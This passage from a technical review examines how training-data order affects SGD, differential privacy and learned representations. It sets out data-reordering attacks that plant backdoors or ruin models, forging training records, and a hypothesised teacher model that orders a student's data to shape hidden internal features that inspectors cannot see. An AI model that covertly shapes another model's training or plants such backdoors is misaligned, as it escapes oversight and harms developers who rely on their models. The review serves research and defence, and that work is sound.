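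They also propose an improvement called FlipFlop, which reverses the order in every second epoch. Later steps in an epoch weaken the effect of earlier ones, and the reversal spreads this weakening more evenly. In the two-loss example, always taking A before B leaves the model near −0.74 at the end of each epoch, although the minimum is at −0.6. With FlipFlop, epochs end alternately near −0.68 and −0.63. They prove the gains for quadratic losses. In later experiments on neural networks, Lu, Guo and De Sa (2022) found in *GraB* that FlipFlop did about as well as plain reshuffling.

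Their own method, GraB (short for gradient balancing), looks for an order in which the errors of single gradients cancel quickly. Each error is the gradient's difference from the mean gradient, and training converges faster the smaller the running sum of these errors stays throughout the epoch. In a random order, the sum grows to about the square root of $N$, while the best known methods keep it almost constant.

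Suppose four examples have gradients that differ from the mean by +1, +1, −1 and −1, in that order, so the running total of the differences reaches 2. GraB keeps a separate signed total that starts at zero. For each example, it either adds or subtracts the difference, whichever leaves the signed total closer to zero. It then fills the next epoch's order from the front with the examples it added and from the back with those it subtracted. If ties count as subtractions, GraB subtracts the first and third examples and adds the second and fourth, so the next epoch runs second, fourth, third, first. The differences are now +1, −1, −1 and +1, and the running total stays between −1 and 1.

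A network's gradients change during the epoch, so GraB uses the previous epoch's mean gradient as an estimate of the current one. Real networks have millions of parameters, so GraB stores a few running vectors instead of every example's gradient. Lu and colleagues tested it on image classifiers and language models, using settings tuned for reshuffling, and it generally lowered training and validation loss faster than reshuffling did.

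Lu and colleagues took the order from the end of a GraB run and reused it throughout a new run. It worked as well as GraB on a convex problem but not on a neural network. They suggest that the best order depends on which minimum the model is approaching. GraB also works best with a separate gradient for each example, which ordinary software doesn't supply because it adds up the gradients in a batch.

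In theory, GraB's error shrinks like $1/(N^2K^2)$, and Cha and colleagues prove that no choice of orders can improve on this dependence on $N$ and $K$ for strongly convex problems in general. Random order is therefore a safe default, but it is well short of the best possible.

### When the examples depend on one another

These results all concern how fast a model can fit a given training set. How well that set represents its source is a separate question that depends on how the examples came about.

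A series of measurements is a Markov chain if each value depends on the past only through the value before it. Suppose that every value has variance $s^2$ and that values $k$ steps apart have correlation $\rho^k$. With $\rho=0.9$, neighbouring values are very similar, but the correlation falls to 0.35 after 10 steps and below 0.01 after 44. This decline in dependence with distance is called mixing. When a chain mixes slowly, each value is largely predictable from earlier ones, so it adds little new information.

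For $n$ independent values, the variance of their average is $s^2/n$. For the chain, the correlations between all the pairs add to it, and for large $n$ it becomes

$$\frac{s^2}{n}\bigl(1+2\rho+2\rho^2+\cdots\bigr)=\frac{s^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

At $\rho=0.9$ the last fraction is 19, so a thousand observations estimate the mean about as precisely as $1000/19\approx53$ independent ones. This equivalent number of independent observations is called the effective sample size. The standard error, the typical distance between the sample average and the true mean, is $\sqrt{19}\approx4.4$ times as large as for a thousand independent observations. Effective sample size depends on what is being estimated. If the values are normally distributed, the same thousand observations estimate the variance about as precisely as 105 independent ones.

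A defender who looks for poisoning by checking whether the average has moved might set the alarm at two standard errors, which is a shift of $0.06s$ for independent data and $0.28s$ for the chain. An attacker who raises individual values by $3s$ could alter about 21 of the thousand before reaching the first threshold and about 92 before reaching the second. Using the lower threshold for the chain would raise a false alarm on about 65% of clean samples if the data are normally distributed.

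The original order can help reveal altered values. In the clean series, predicting a value from the previous one typically leaves an error of only $0.44s$, so an isolated jump of $3s$ stands out. Someone who sees only a shuffled copy can't make this check. An attacker could partly evade the check by raising a long run of neighbouring values, which leaves a visible jump only at each end.

Dependence also makes training on a live stream noisier. Take the toy learner from earlier, which moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards each number it receives. After a long run on independent data, the variance of its estimate is $s^2\eta/(2-\eta)$. On the Markov chain this grows by the factor

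$$\frac{1+\rho(1-\eta)}{1-\rho(1-\eta)},$$

which is 17.3 for $\rho=0.9$ and $\eta=0.01$, so the typical error is about 4.2 times larger. The cause is that several numbers in a row tend to push the estimate the same way. The long-run average of this learner's estimate is still correct. In more complicated models, where examples differ in curvature as well as gradient, the dependence can shift the average too.

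Storing the thousand numbers and shuffling them keeps successive steps from pushing the same way for long, so the learner settles closer to the average of the file. But that average is still only as accurate as the average of 53 independent numbers, and training for more epochs doesn't improve it.

### A privacy guarantee for the wrong kind of sampling

In privacy-preserving training, the difference between shuffled and independent batches can make a security guarantee wrong. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of a computation. If $M$ is the training procedure and $D$ and $D'$ are two datasets that differ in one record, then for every set $S$ of possible results,

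$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means an observer can learn little about whether a particular record was in the data. It also limits what an attacker can achieve by changing one record. The standard method, DP-SGD, caps the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise at every step. Choosing batches at random gives extra protection because the observer doesn't know which step used the record.

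The usual calculation of $\varepsilon$ assumes Poisson subsampling, in which each record joins each batch independently with a fixed probability. This gives batches of varying size and needs random access to the whole dataset, so most software shuffles the data instead. According to *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024), even the 2016 paper that introduced DP-SGD used shuffling in practice and assumed independent sampling to simplify the analysis.

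They calculated how much this matters for one epoch of 10,000 steps with $\delta=10^{-6}$. With noise at half the gradient cap, $\varepsilon$ is below 1.96 for independent sampling but above 10.99 for shuffling, so the factor $e^\varepsilon$ is about 60,000 instead of 7. Batches in a fixed, unshuffled order have an $\varepsilon$ of about 11.00, so in the worst case shuffling added almost no protection.

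The reason is that shuffled batches depend on each other. In each epoch, the target record is in exactly one batch, and all batches have the same size. In the worst case Chua and colleagues construct, the results from batches without the target therefore help reveal which batch contains it. Under Poisson subsampling, the other batches provide no such information.

This bound assumes the worst possible data and an observer who sees every noisy step. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) used simulated attacks to estimate the leakage for 101 combinations of settings from two published studies. In about two-thirds of them, shuffling leaked substantially more than the calculation for independent sampling allowed. The largest gap was for a language model, where the calculated $\varepsilon$ was 3.0 and the measured $\varepsilon$ was at least 12.7.

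Those attacks assumed a very strong attacker, who could choose the gradients of the other records. In tests on a small image classifier, where the attacker could plant only one marker gradient in each batch, the measured $\varepsilon$ was 3.46 against a calculated 1.0 with batches of 100, but 0.96 with batches of 1,000. Without the markers, the measured $\varepsilon$ stayed below the calculated value. So when a guarantee is wrong, the stated limit no longer holds against the attackers it was supposed to cover, but an ordinary observer can't necessarily extract the data.

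*Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) describes Poisson subsampling as rarely implemented, and *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) notes that many large-scale systems still prefer shuffled batches for efficiency. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) analyses shuffling directly, including the dependence between steps. Another option is to replace shuffling with random allocation, in which the program uses each person's data in a fixed number of randomly chosen steps, independently of everyone else's. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) gives a faster way to calculate the privacy of this method, and reports that random allocation balances privacy and accuracy better than Poisson subsampling in the applications studied.

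### Where practice stops short of a full shuffle

Many datasets are too large to shuffle in memory, so some programs shuffle only within a buffer. In the version that Annamalai and colleagues tested, the program shuffles the first block of records, makes batches from it and then moves to the next block. If a file holds 50,000 images sorted into ten equal classes and each block has 1,000 images, the first five blocks contain only the first class, however random the order inside them. A record's place in the file also determines, to within one block, when the model trains on it. In a privacy test with 10,000 records and a calculated $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the measured $\varepsilon$ was 0.09 with a full shuffle and 0.29 with blocks of 1,000.

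Other programs form the batches first and then shuffle whole batches, so neighbours in the file always stay together. Annamalai and colleagues searched public code on GitHub and found about 10,800 files that shuffled before batching and 290 that batched before shuffling. The search covered ordinary, non-private training code. In their strongest privacy test, batching first raised the measured $\varepsilon$ from 0.09 to 1.00.

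The faster rates rely on repeated epochs, which single-pass training doesn't have. According to the bounds that Safran and Shamir collect, the best worst-case error for reshuffling after one epoch is of order $1/N$, the same as for sampling with replacement. With only one pass, an example that comes at an unfavourable time also doesn't get another position in a later epoch.

A curriculum deliberately departs from random order, typically by moving from easy examples to harder ones. Early gradients then represent the easy examples rather than the whole set. *The Order Is The Message* credits Bengio and colleagues with showing in 2009 that this can speed up learning. It also cites thousands of later experiments by Wu and colleagues, in which curricula brought only marginal benefits on clean data when training ran to convergence.

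Training in stages has a similar effect on order, even if the developer shuffles fully within each stage. If a model trains on a million examples and then on a thousand more, those thousand are certain to be the last it sees. If both sets were shuffled together, each of the thousand would have about a 0.1% chance of being among the last thousand. In one test of GraB, the new order applied only to the fine-tuning data for BERT-Tiny, a small language model that was already pretrained.

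When a model trains on live feedback, as in nightly updates from chatbot ratings, a full shuffle is impossible because the later examples don't exist yet. A random batch of today's ratings gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of today's average loss, but not necessarily of tomorrow's, which will be computed over different ratings.

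## Can the order of training data teach a model something?

In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux argues that the order of training examples can carry usable information that no single example contains, and that shuffling discards it. Shuffling is meant to average out order effects, on the assumption that they are noise.

As described earlier, one batch's gradient changes the next step through the next batch's Hessian. Over an epoch, these changes push the model slightly in some direction. Reshuffling changes that direction from one epoch to the next, so the pushes mostly cancel, whereas a fixed order keeps the push roughly the same. Over 500 epochs, equal pushes in one direction add up to 500 times a single push, while pushes in random directions typically add up to about $\sqrt{500}\approx22$ times. Sweeney derives the same two growth rates for optimizers with memory, provided the local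 approximation still holds and later training damps earlier disturbances.

### Four orders of the same data

LeDoux tested the idea on addition modulo 9,973, which works like adding hours on a clock with 9,973 hours. For example, 9,000 + 2,000 gives 11,000 − 9,973 = 1,027. The training set had 300,000 of the roughly 99.5 million possible pairs of numbers, or 0.3%. The model was a two-layer transformer, a very small version of the kind of network used in language models. LeDoux trained it with AdamW in batches of 256, so each epoch took about 1,170 steps.

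Four runs used the same training pairs, starting parameters and settings, and differed only in the order of the pairs. Each run stopped when the model got 99.5% of a million unseen pairs right, or after 5,000 epochs.

| Order of the training pairs | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|
| Sorted in strides of 99, same order every epoch | 99.5% at epoch 487 |
| One random order, same order every epoch | 99.5% at epoch 659 |
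| Reshuffled every epoch | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs |
| Sorted by the answer, same order every epoch | 0.01% after 5,000 epochs |

Random guessing would score 0.01%. The reshuffled model memorised all its training pairs but could hardly answer any others. Networks trained on modular arithmetic often memorise first and generalise much later, a delay known as grokking, so the reshuffled model might eventually have generalised too. The model trained on pairs sorted by answer couldn't learn even the training pairs. Each of its batches contained only eight or nine neighbouring answers, and the next batch had different ones.

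LeDoux repeated the two successful orders with six random seeds, each giving different starting parameters and different training pairs. The fixed random order worked every time, within 700 epochs. The stride order worked five times out of six, and the other run stalled at 20–25% accuracy. But LeDoux ran the reshuffled order, the baseline for the experiment's most important comparison, only once.

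### From the stride to a frequency

The best evidence that the order affected what the model learned comes from inside the network. A network can do modular addition by placing the numbers around a circle, with the number $a$ at the angle

$$\frac{2\pi k a}{9973}.$$

Here $k$, a whole number called the frequency, is how many times the numbers go round the circle as $a$ runs from 0 to 9,972. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles. Because 9,973 is prime, every frequency from 1 to 9,972 gives each number its own angle, so no frequency suits the task better than another.

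In the stride order, the first number of the pair goes up in steps of 99 (0, 99, 198 and so on), then starts again from 1, then from 2. In the model trained in this order, frequency 101 was the strongest in the number representations by the third epoch, and it was the strongest in all six seeds, including the one that stalled. LeDoux predicts this frequency by dividing the modulus by the stride and rounding (9,973/99 ≈ 100.7). In short runs with strides of 50 and 150, the rule predicted frequencies of 199 and 66, and both appeared.

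The likely reason is that a step of 99 at frequency 101 goes once round the circle and then less than one degree further (101 × 99 = 9,999, just 26 more than 9,973). Each first number appears in about 30 training pairs, so a batch contains about nine first numbers. At frequency 101, these are within about 8 degrees of each other in nearly all batches, but at most other frequencies they would be spread out.

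The same closeness makes frequency 101 too coarse to work alone, because two answers that differ by 99 have almost the same angle. The model added finer frequencies by doubling. Frequency 202 became prominent at epoch 21, 404 at epoch 39 and 808 at epoch 61, and accuracy on unseen pairs rose as they accumulated. With the fixed random order, the model first settled on frequency 2,205, which is unrelated to 99, and later relied most on 3,234.

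No training pair contains the number 99 as a stride, so the model can only have learned it from the order of the pairs. In that sense, the order taught it something. But the order determined which of many equally valid ways to add the model learned, and did not change any correct answer. Someone who tested only the finished model's answers could not tell which order had produced it.

It is less clear that the sequence of batches was responsible. Sorting the pairs also determines which of them share a batch, and a stride-ordered batch would contain first numbers 99 apart even if the batches came in random order. LeDoux treats the make-up of batches and their sequence as one thing and leaves separating them to later work. A simple control would be to form the batches once and shuffle their order at every epoch, as some programs already do. If frequency 101 still appeared, the proposed mechanism,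 which works between consecutive batches, would not be needed to explain it.

### What the 85% measures

LeDoux also tried to measure how much of the gradient depends on order. At a chosen epoch, the program saves the model, trains for one epoch in the real order and averages all the batch gradients into one vector $g$. It then returns to the saved model, trains for three separately shuffled epochs, and averages the gradients from those. The direction of this second average, written as a vector $\hat c$ of length 1, represents what the data would do in any order. The program then splits the real gradient into two parts at right angles:

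$$g=(\hat c^{\top}g)\,\hat c+r.$$

LeDoux calls the first part the content component and the remainder $r$ the ordering component. The reported value of $\|r\|^2/\|g\|^2$, averaged over training, was 83% for the stride order, 84% for the fixed random order, 87% for reshuffling and 89% for sorting by the answer. LeDoux summarises these figures as about 85% of each epoch's cumulative gradient norm, although the formula uses squared norms.

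The figure measures how far one epoch's average gradient differs from that of a typical shuffle, whether or not the difference helps. Reshuffling scored higher than both of the orders that worked, so the figure can't measure useful information. LeDoux accepts this and describes the figure as the channel's bandwidth. Sweeney, in what seems to be the only published response, says the measurement is compatible with the theory of optimizer memory but notes that a large share of the gradient may not have a large effect on where training ends.

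The figure is probably too high as well, because three shuffles give only a noisy estimate, $\hat c$, of the order-free direction. Independent noise tilts $\hat c$ away from the true direction, which on average shortens the content part and lengthens the remainder. The noise therefore tends to inflate the ordering share, whereas LeDoux argues that it makes the share a lower bound. If the two parts really had equal length, the true share would be 50%, but an estimate from three shuffles would give about 63%.

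A second measurement, made at single steps, has a more basic problem. LeDoux calculated the effect of the previous batch by multiplying its gradient by the next batch's Hessian and the learning rate. For the two successful orders, this gave a vector more than 30 times as long as the observed gradient. LeDoux then calculated the content term by adding the observed gradient to this vector, which barely changed it, so the two terms had to be almost identical. LeDoux reports this as a striking result. The calculation also assumes plain SGD steps, but training used AdamW, whose steps were nearly at right angles to the gradient.

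### Does it work outside this task?

The results in the table don't depend on either of these measurements, but a fixed order had a much smaller advantage on an easier version of the task. With a modulus of 97 and 2,500 training pairs (26.5% of all pairs), every order LeDoux tried in this comparison succeeded. The table shows the average number of epochs over five seeds at three strengths of weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step and helps networks generalise on this task.

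| Weight decay | Stride order | Fixed random order | Reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 230 | 230 | 253 |
| 0.05 | 390 | 381 | 437 |
| 0.01 | 1,375 | 1,206 | 1,776 |

Training in the fixed random order took 9% fewer epochs than reshuffling at the strongest weight decay and 32% fewer at the weakest. LeDoux concludes that order matters most when the examples alone give too weak a signal, which fits both experiments. The dramatic result therefore comes from a setting chosen to make reshuffling fail. All four runs at 9,973 used the same training settings, and LeDoux did not check whether the reshuffled model would have succeeded with others.

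The abstract misleadingly describes 300,000 pairs as "well below established sample complexity lower bounds". The figure used for comparison, about 4.6 million pairs, comes from a proof that roughly this many are enough, which doesn't show that fewer would be insufficient. LeDoux says in the discussion that the experiment violates no proven lower bound.

Modular addition is also unusually well suited to fixed orders. Any arrangement of the numbers on a circle contains some periodic pattern, and for this task any such pattern corresponds to a usable frequency. LeDoux says this is why even a random order worked, and that a consistent order might not help on tasks where the solution has no such link to the order of the data.

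Results on ordinary data give little sign of a general benefit from repeating an order. *Learning to Shuffle* (2026) compares several orders on standard tasks such as recognising digits and predicting house prices. A scheme that keeps reshuffling blocks of examples generally reached a lower training loss than one random order reused throughout. On MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, all the orders tied. Both results are for training loss, which doesn't directly measure generalisation, where LeDoux found the difference.

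No one seems to have published a replication of LeDoux's experiment, or a version of it on another task. A replication would take little work or compute, as the code is public and the main result takes less than 36 hours on one graphics card.

### Curricula

Curricula offer a larger body of evidence on whether a deliberate order helps, because many studies compare them with random order on the same data. *When Do Curricula Work* (2021), the study by Wu and colleagues mentioned earlier, found that curricula did help on the CIFAR-100 photographs when training time was short or the labels were noisy.

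For language models, the results are mixed. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of text. They sorted the same text samples by the age at which people usually learn the words, by word frequency, or by the variety of verbs. Most grammar skills hardly changed. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of question by about 9 percentage points on average, but gave no benefit at 410 million parameters. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on another grammatical construction by about 14 points.

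Random order also made late training less stable in the smaller models, but this difference mostly disappeared in larger ones. When Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb-based order in a small model, much of its accuracy advantage disappeared, so the direction of the sorting mattered. They warn that sorting also changed when each kind of source appeared in training. For example, sorting by word frequency put more code early and more web text late, so the effect may have come from the changing mixture of sources.

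Two other studies found clearer gains. Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, agree that curricula based on human ideas of difficulty have had little success in pretraining. They instead sorted examples by estimates of how much each one affects the model's output, and beat random order by more than 10 percentage points on benchmarks. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) separates the effect of order from that of selection by shuffling the data a curriculum had used up to its best checkpoint and training again. The shuffled version beat the ordinary random baseline, but the ordered version did better still. The comparison favours the curriculum, though, because it stops at the point where the ordered run performed best.

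So order can affect language models, but how much it matters, and whether it helps or hurts, depends on how the developer sorts the data. None of this tests LeDoux's mechanism directly. Elgaar and Amiri's models went through the data once, so no order repeated and its effect couldn't build up over hundreds of epochs. A curriculum also changes the mix of examples at each stage of training, which can affect the model even if the exact sequence within each stage doesn't matter.

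### How recently a model learned something

Order can also leave a trace in a model without improving it. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a made-up one, so the model couldn't recognise anyone from its earlier training. They split the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another. Then they asked the model about the names in a new way and recorded its activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a question.

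When the researchers averaged the activations for each group and projected the averages onto a suitable plane, the six points lay roughly on a straight line in the order of training. A simple linear classifier, trained on the activations for some of the people, identified whether other people came from the first or last group with about 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers trained a model on all six groups mixed together from the start, the classifier did no better than guessing.

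The position on the line mostly reflects how recently the model trained on a group. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on an old group again, that group moved to the recent end. But recency is not the only factor. Training on one group for 15 epochs instead of 5 also moved it toward that end, and the classifier still reached about 63% accuracy after 30 further epochs on all the groups shuffled together, when every group was equally recent. The shuffled training therefore weakened the trace of the original order but did not erase it.

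They checked whether the classifier was only picking up the model's confidence or the overall size of its activations. Balancing the groups on such measures made little difference at most positions in the text. They also took a model that had learned two groups in sequence and fine-tuned it to state which group a name came from. It was right 79.8% of the time for names left out of that fine-tuning. The model can use this information when trained to, but there is no evidence yet that it does so otherwise.

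This is coarser than LeDoux's claim. The signal separated large blocks of training, each with thousands of people, but was weak for individual questions. When every person appeared in both stages with different questions, the classifier identified a question's stage only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed even that weak signal. The experiments used made-up names and models of up to 8 billion parameters, and it isn't known whether the same trace forms when a model trains from scratch.

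### A teacher that controls the order

LeDoux's main safety worry is that a model could learn to order another model's training data in ways that speed up its learning, without anyone intending this. Developers often use one model, the teacher, to write or select training data for another, the student. Suppose the teacher also decides the order of the data and is rewarded in its own training when the student does well. If some orders make the student learn faster, training will favour a teacher that produces them, even if the teacher doesn't know why they work. A human attacker could also reorder clean data to cause harm, but this is not LeDoux's main concern.

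Such an order might also affect which internal solution the student develops, as the stride did, and the reward would not reflect this. An inspector who read every example would find nothing wrong, and the student's scores would look better than usual. If each student became the teacher of the next one, the effect could grow over several generations. LeDoux thinks some production systems probably already meet the conditions for this, but does not name any.

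The logic is sound in that optimisation does find shortcuts nobody planned, but LeDoux did not train a teacher, so every step after the first is a prediction. The argument that a teacher would find a good order relies on the success of the fixed random order, which LeDoux attributes to the special structure of modular addition. The successful orders also had to repeat for hundreds of epochs, while large language models are often trained on most of their data only once. GraB shows that software can find orders that speed up training, but it uses the student's own gradients. A teacher that received only a final score would have a much harder search and could probably raise that score more easily by choosing better examples.

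There is also no evidence yet that an order chosen for performance would cause harm. In LeDoux's experiment, the stride changed the frequencies inside the network, but the network still learned to add correctly. In a large model, the order that promotes one feature might interfere with thousands of others, which LeDoux calls the most important open question. One test would be to let a teacher control only the order of a fixed dataset, reward it for the student's score, and then train a second student on the same data with reshuffling. For a positive result, the two students would need to differ consistently, over many seeds, in some behaviour that the reward did not measure.

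## What can an attacker do by reordering clean data?

A human attacker can look for harmful orders directly, without a teacher model. In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues introduced attacks that ruin a model, slow its training or plant a backdoor without adding or altering any training example. The attacker's code only has to be somewhere between the stored data and the model, such as in the operating system, the disk or the software that draws random batches. In a large project, different organisations may control these components.

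The weaker of the two attackers has no access to the model and knows nothing about the data in advance, but he intercepts every batch before it reaches the model. During the first epoch, he lets training run normally while he stores the data and trains his own smaller surrogate model on the same batches. From the second epoch on, he ranks the stored data by the surrogate's loss and delivers them in an order he chooses. The stronger attacker can compute the real model's losses, but this gave him little advantage in tests of regrouping on CIFAR-10.

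Ideally, the attacker would choose the order that maximises the order-dependent term in the expansion over an epoch, but that takes too much computation. Ranking examples by loss takes less, and it can serve as a substitute because examples that a model gets badly wrong usually have large gradients. Shumailov and colleagues tried four orders: rising loss, falling loss, and two that alternate between the upper and lower halves of the ranking.

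### Reordering batches and regrouping examples

An attacker in this position can reorder the batches without changing their contents. He can also regroup the examples into different batches, with each example still appearing once per epoch. (Shumailov and colleagues call this batch reshuffling, which is easy to confuse with ordinary reshuffling.) Or he can replace some examples with repeats of others.

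The table shows test accuracy under the first two attacks with batches of 32. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and AGNews contains news stories sorted by topic. Each range covers the four orders. With stored data, the attacker reused the data saved in the first epoch, while with fresh data the attacker worked on newly drawn batches at every epoch.

| Dataset | No attack | Batches reordered, stored | Batches reordered, fresh | Examples regrouped, stored | Examples regrouped, fresh |
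|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 89.4–90.3% | 26.1–31.0% | 10.6–35.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 72.4–74.9% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.6–62.4% |
| AGNews | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 90.1–91.0% | 56.5–89.2% | 49.7–88.5% |

Each figure comes from a single run, at the epoch with the lowest test loss. When the attacker regrouped stored CIFAR-10 data, that was the first epoch, before the attack began. The 26–31% accuracy is therefore what the model reached before the attack. For almost all of the remaining epochs, its accuracy was close to the chance level of 10%.

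Reordering whole batches lowers accuracy much less than the first results suggest. On CIFAR-10, reordering stored batches lowered accuracy by about 12 points, but reordering fresh ones lowered it by at most 1.6 points at any batch size tested. Normal training on these photographs randomly crops and rotates each image each time it is used, so the model rarely sees exactly the same picture twice. An attacker who replays stored batches removes this variation as well as changing the order. Models attacked this way got over 99% of their training images right while their test accuracy fell, which is typical of memorisation. On AGNews, which has no images to crop or rotate, reordering made almost no difference with stored or fresh data. A run on stored batches in random order would show how much of the 12-point drop is due to order, but Shumailov and colleagues don't report one.

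Regrouping does more harm because it makes the batches differ more from each other. If single examples have gradients with standard deviation $\sigma$, the averages of random batches of 32 have a standard deviation of only $\sigma/\sqrt{32}\approx0.18\sigma$. Sorting the examples before forming the batches keeps most of the original spread. Shumailov and colleagues work this out for a model with one parameter, a small learning rate and normally distributed gradients with mean $\mu$. If all curvatures lie between $m$ and $M$, falling order is certain to raise the expected order-dependent term when

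$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\ \ge\ \sqrt{\pi}\left(\frac{M}{m}-1\right).$$

If the largest curvature is 20% above the smallest, the threshold is 0.35. Single examples with $\sigma=\mu$ are well above it, but random batches of 32 such examples have a ratio of 0.18, which is below it. This explains why regrouping has more effect but not how much damage it does, because a larger order-dependent term doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy.

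They saw the same difference when fitting a straight line to noisy points. When single points arrived sorted by error, the line kept swinging around the best fit without reaching it, but it still converged when batches of four were reordered. *Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) analyses regrouping attacks on minimax problems, in which some parameters minimise the loss and others maximise it. With enough epochs $K$, the error still shrinks roughly like $1/K^2$, as it does for the worst orders in ordinary minimisation. Such results do not cover the collapse on CIFAR-10, because the network's loss is not convex and the learning rate of 0.1 is a hundred times PyTorch's default for Adam, the optimizer used.

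### Is it only the order?

Shumailov and colleagues write that their attacks "only change the order in which data are supplied". This is accurate when the attacker reorders whole batches. It is also accurate when the attacker moves examples between batches, if "order" means the sequence of single examples, but the attacker then also chooses which examples are used together in each training step. In one of their tests, every batch contained images from a single class. A random shuffle of CIFAR-10 would produce a single-class batch of 32 with a probability of about $10^{-31}$.

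In many image classifiers, regrouping examples into different batches also changes the loss. ResNet-18, the network attacked on CIFAR-10, uses batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network using their average and spread over the current batch. An example's loss therefore depends on which others share its batch, and the average loss depends on the order. *On the Training Instability of Shuffling SGD with Batch Normalization* (2023) defines a separate loss function for each permutation. *Characterizing & Finding Good Data Orderings for Fast Convergence* (2022) omits batch normalisation from its experiments with single-class batches because of suspected side effects.

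Batch normalisation may account for part of the damage on photographs, because it can make a network rely on the make-up of its training batches. When the attacker regrouped stored CIFAR-100 data into batches of 32, the models got at least 96% of training images right but at most 31% of test images, a gap that such reliance could produce. Batch normalisation can't be the whole explanation, since the AGNews model didn't use it and still lost up to 41 points at the same batch size when the attacker regrouped fresh data.

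Unlike either of these, replacement changes the examples' weights in the average loss, because the attacker repeats some examples and omits others. Training would therefore move toward a different minimum even if the attacker delivered the selected examples in random order.

### Delaying training with one bad epoch

Reordering the data in a single epoch can have a lasting effect. Shumailov and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, attacking only the tenth and using random orders for the rest. Single-class batches did the most damage and undid much of what the model had learned. Merely sorting whole batches by rising loss still left test accuracy about 3 points lower at epoch 100. The standard deviation between runs on these image tasks was 1–3 points, so some of that gap may be chance.

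### Clean examples that imitate poison

The backdoor attack works because a training step uses only the average gradient of a batch, and very different batches can have nearly the same average. Suppose a model has one parameter and a poisoned example would contribute a gradient of 2. Two clean examples with gradients of 5 and −1 have the same average gradient, so a step on those two moves the parameter exactly as the poisoned example would have.

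To plant a backdoor, the attacker computes the gradient that a batch of images with his trigger and false labels would produce. He then looks for genuine, correctly labelled images whose average gradient is close to it, and trains the model on those. The triggered images never enter training. An exact match is practically impossible with millions of parameters, so Shumailov and colleagues drew 300 candidate batches at random and kept the closest. Small errors did not matter much, because the model learned the backdoor over several batches. Some gradients can't be imitated. For example, if every clean gradient has the form $(x,2x)$, no average of them equals $(1,1)$.

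The same principle appears in research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove an example's influence from a trained model. A dishonest developer might alter the record of a training run to hide that the run used a particular example. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes how to do this by replacing recorded batches with others that give nearly identical updates. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) points out that the forger can replace either that example alone or the entire batch. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves that, for i.i.d. data, the probability of finding a suitable substitute tends to 1 as batches grow.

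Large batches don't help a backdoor attacker in the same way. Their average gradients lie close together, so a typical batch is easy to imitate but an unusual gradient is hard to reach. Suppose the gradients of single examples have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the attacker needs an average within 0.01 of 0.5. Shumailov and colleagues' formula for one parameter gives a 95% chance of success after about 3,600 random batches of 32 examples, but only after about 300 million batches of 128. An attacker who searched more cleverly would need far fewer.

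They tested the backdoor on VGG16, another image classifier, with CIFAR-10 photographs. They used two triggers, a flag-like pattern across the whole image and a set of nine white lines. The table shows trigger accuracy, their name for the attack success rate.

| Batch size | Flag, with model access | Flag, without access | Lines, with model access | Lines, without access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 91% | 56% | 34% | 18% |
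| 64 | 77% | 49% | 25% | 17% |
| 128 | 69% | 68% | 22% | 16% |

In the headline results, the share of triggered images that the model put in the target class was 91% ± 13 when the attacker reordering the data had access to the model and 68% ± 19 when the attacker did not (± gives the standard deviation across target classes). These two results come from different batch sizes, and at a batch size of 32 the attacker without access reached only 56% ± 20. Accuracy on normal images hardly changed. For comparison, ordinary poisoning with altered images reached over 99%, and an unattacked model put about 10% of triggered images in the target class.

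The white lines barely worked without access to the model. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that the attack mainly controls which mistake a model makes on inputs far from its training data. A pattern across the whole image probably moves it further from that data than a few lines do. On news stories, a trigger of 50 commas reached 69% with access to the model and 58% without it at a batch size of 32. At a batch size of 128, it reached at most 5%.

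### Delayed updates in asynchronous training

An attacker can also change the timing of updates without reordering the data. In asynchronous training, many threads (parallel strands of a program) share one set of parameters. Each thread reads the parameters, computes a gradient on its own batch and applies the update without waiting for the others. If other threads have changed the parameters since it read them, its update is stale.

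*Game of Threads* (Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone who controls the operating system can exploit this by pausing and resuming threads. The paper assumes that training runs in a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that prevents even the operating system from altering the data or the model, but the operating system still decides when each thread runs.

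In their simplest attack, the attacker pauses a thread early in training, when the learning rate is 0.1, and resumes it after the other threads have reduced their learning rate to 0.001. The resumed thread's next update still uses the old rate, so it is a hundred times too large. In the earlier two-loss example, the best point is −0.6, where B's gradient is 1.6. A step on B from there moves the parameter by 0.0016 at the later rate and by 0.16 at the old one. Completely ruining an image classifier with over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 usually took several such updates.

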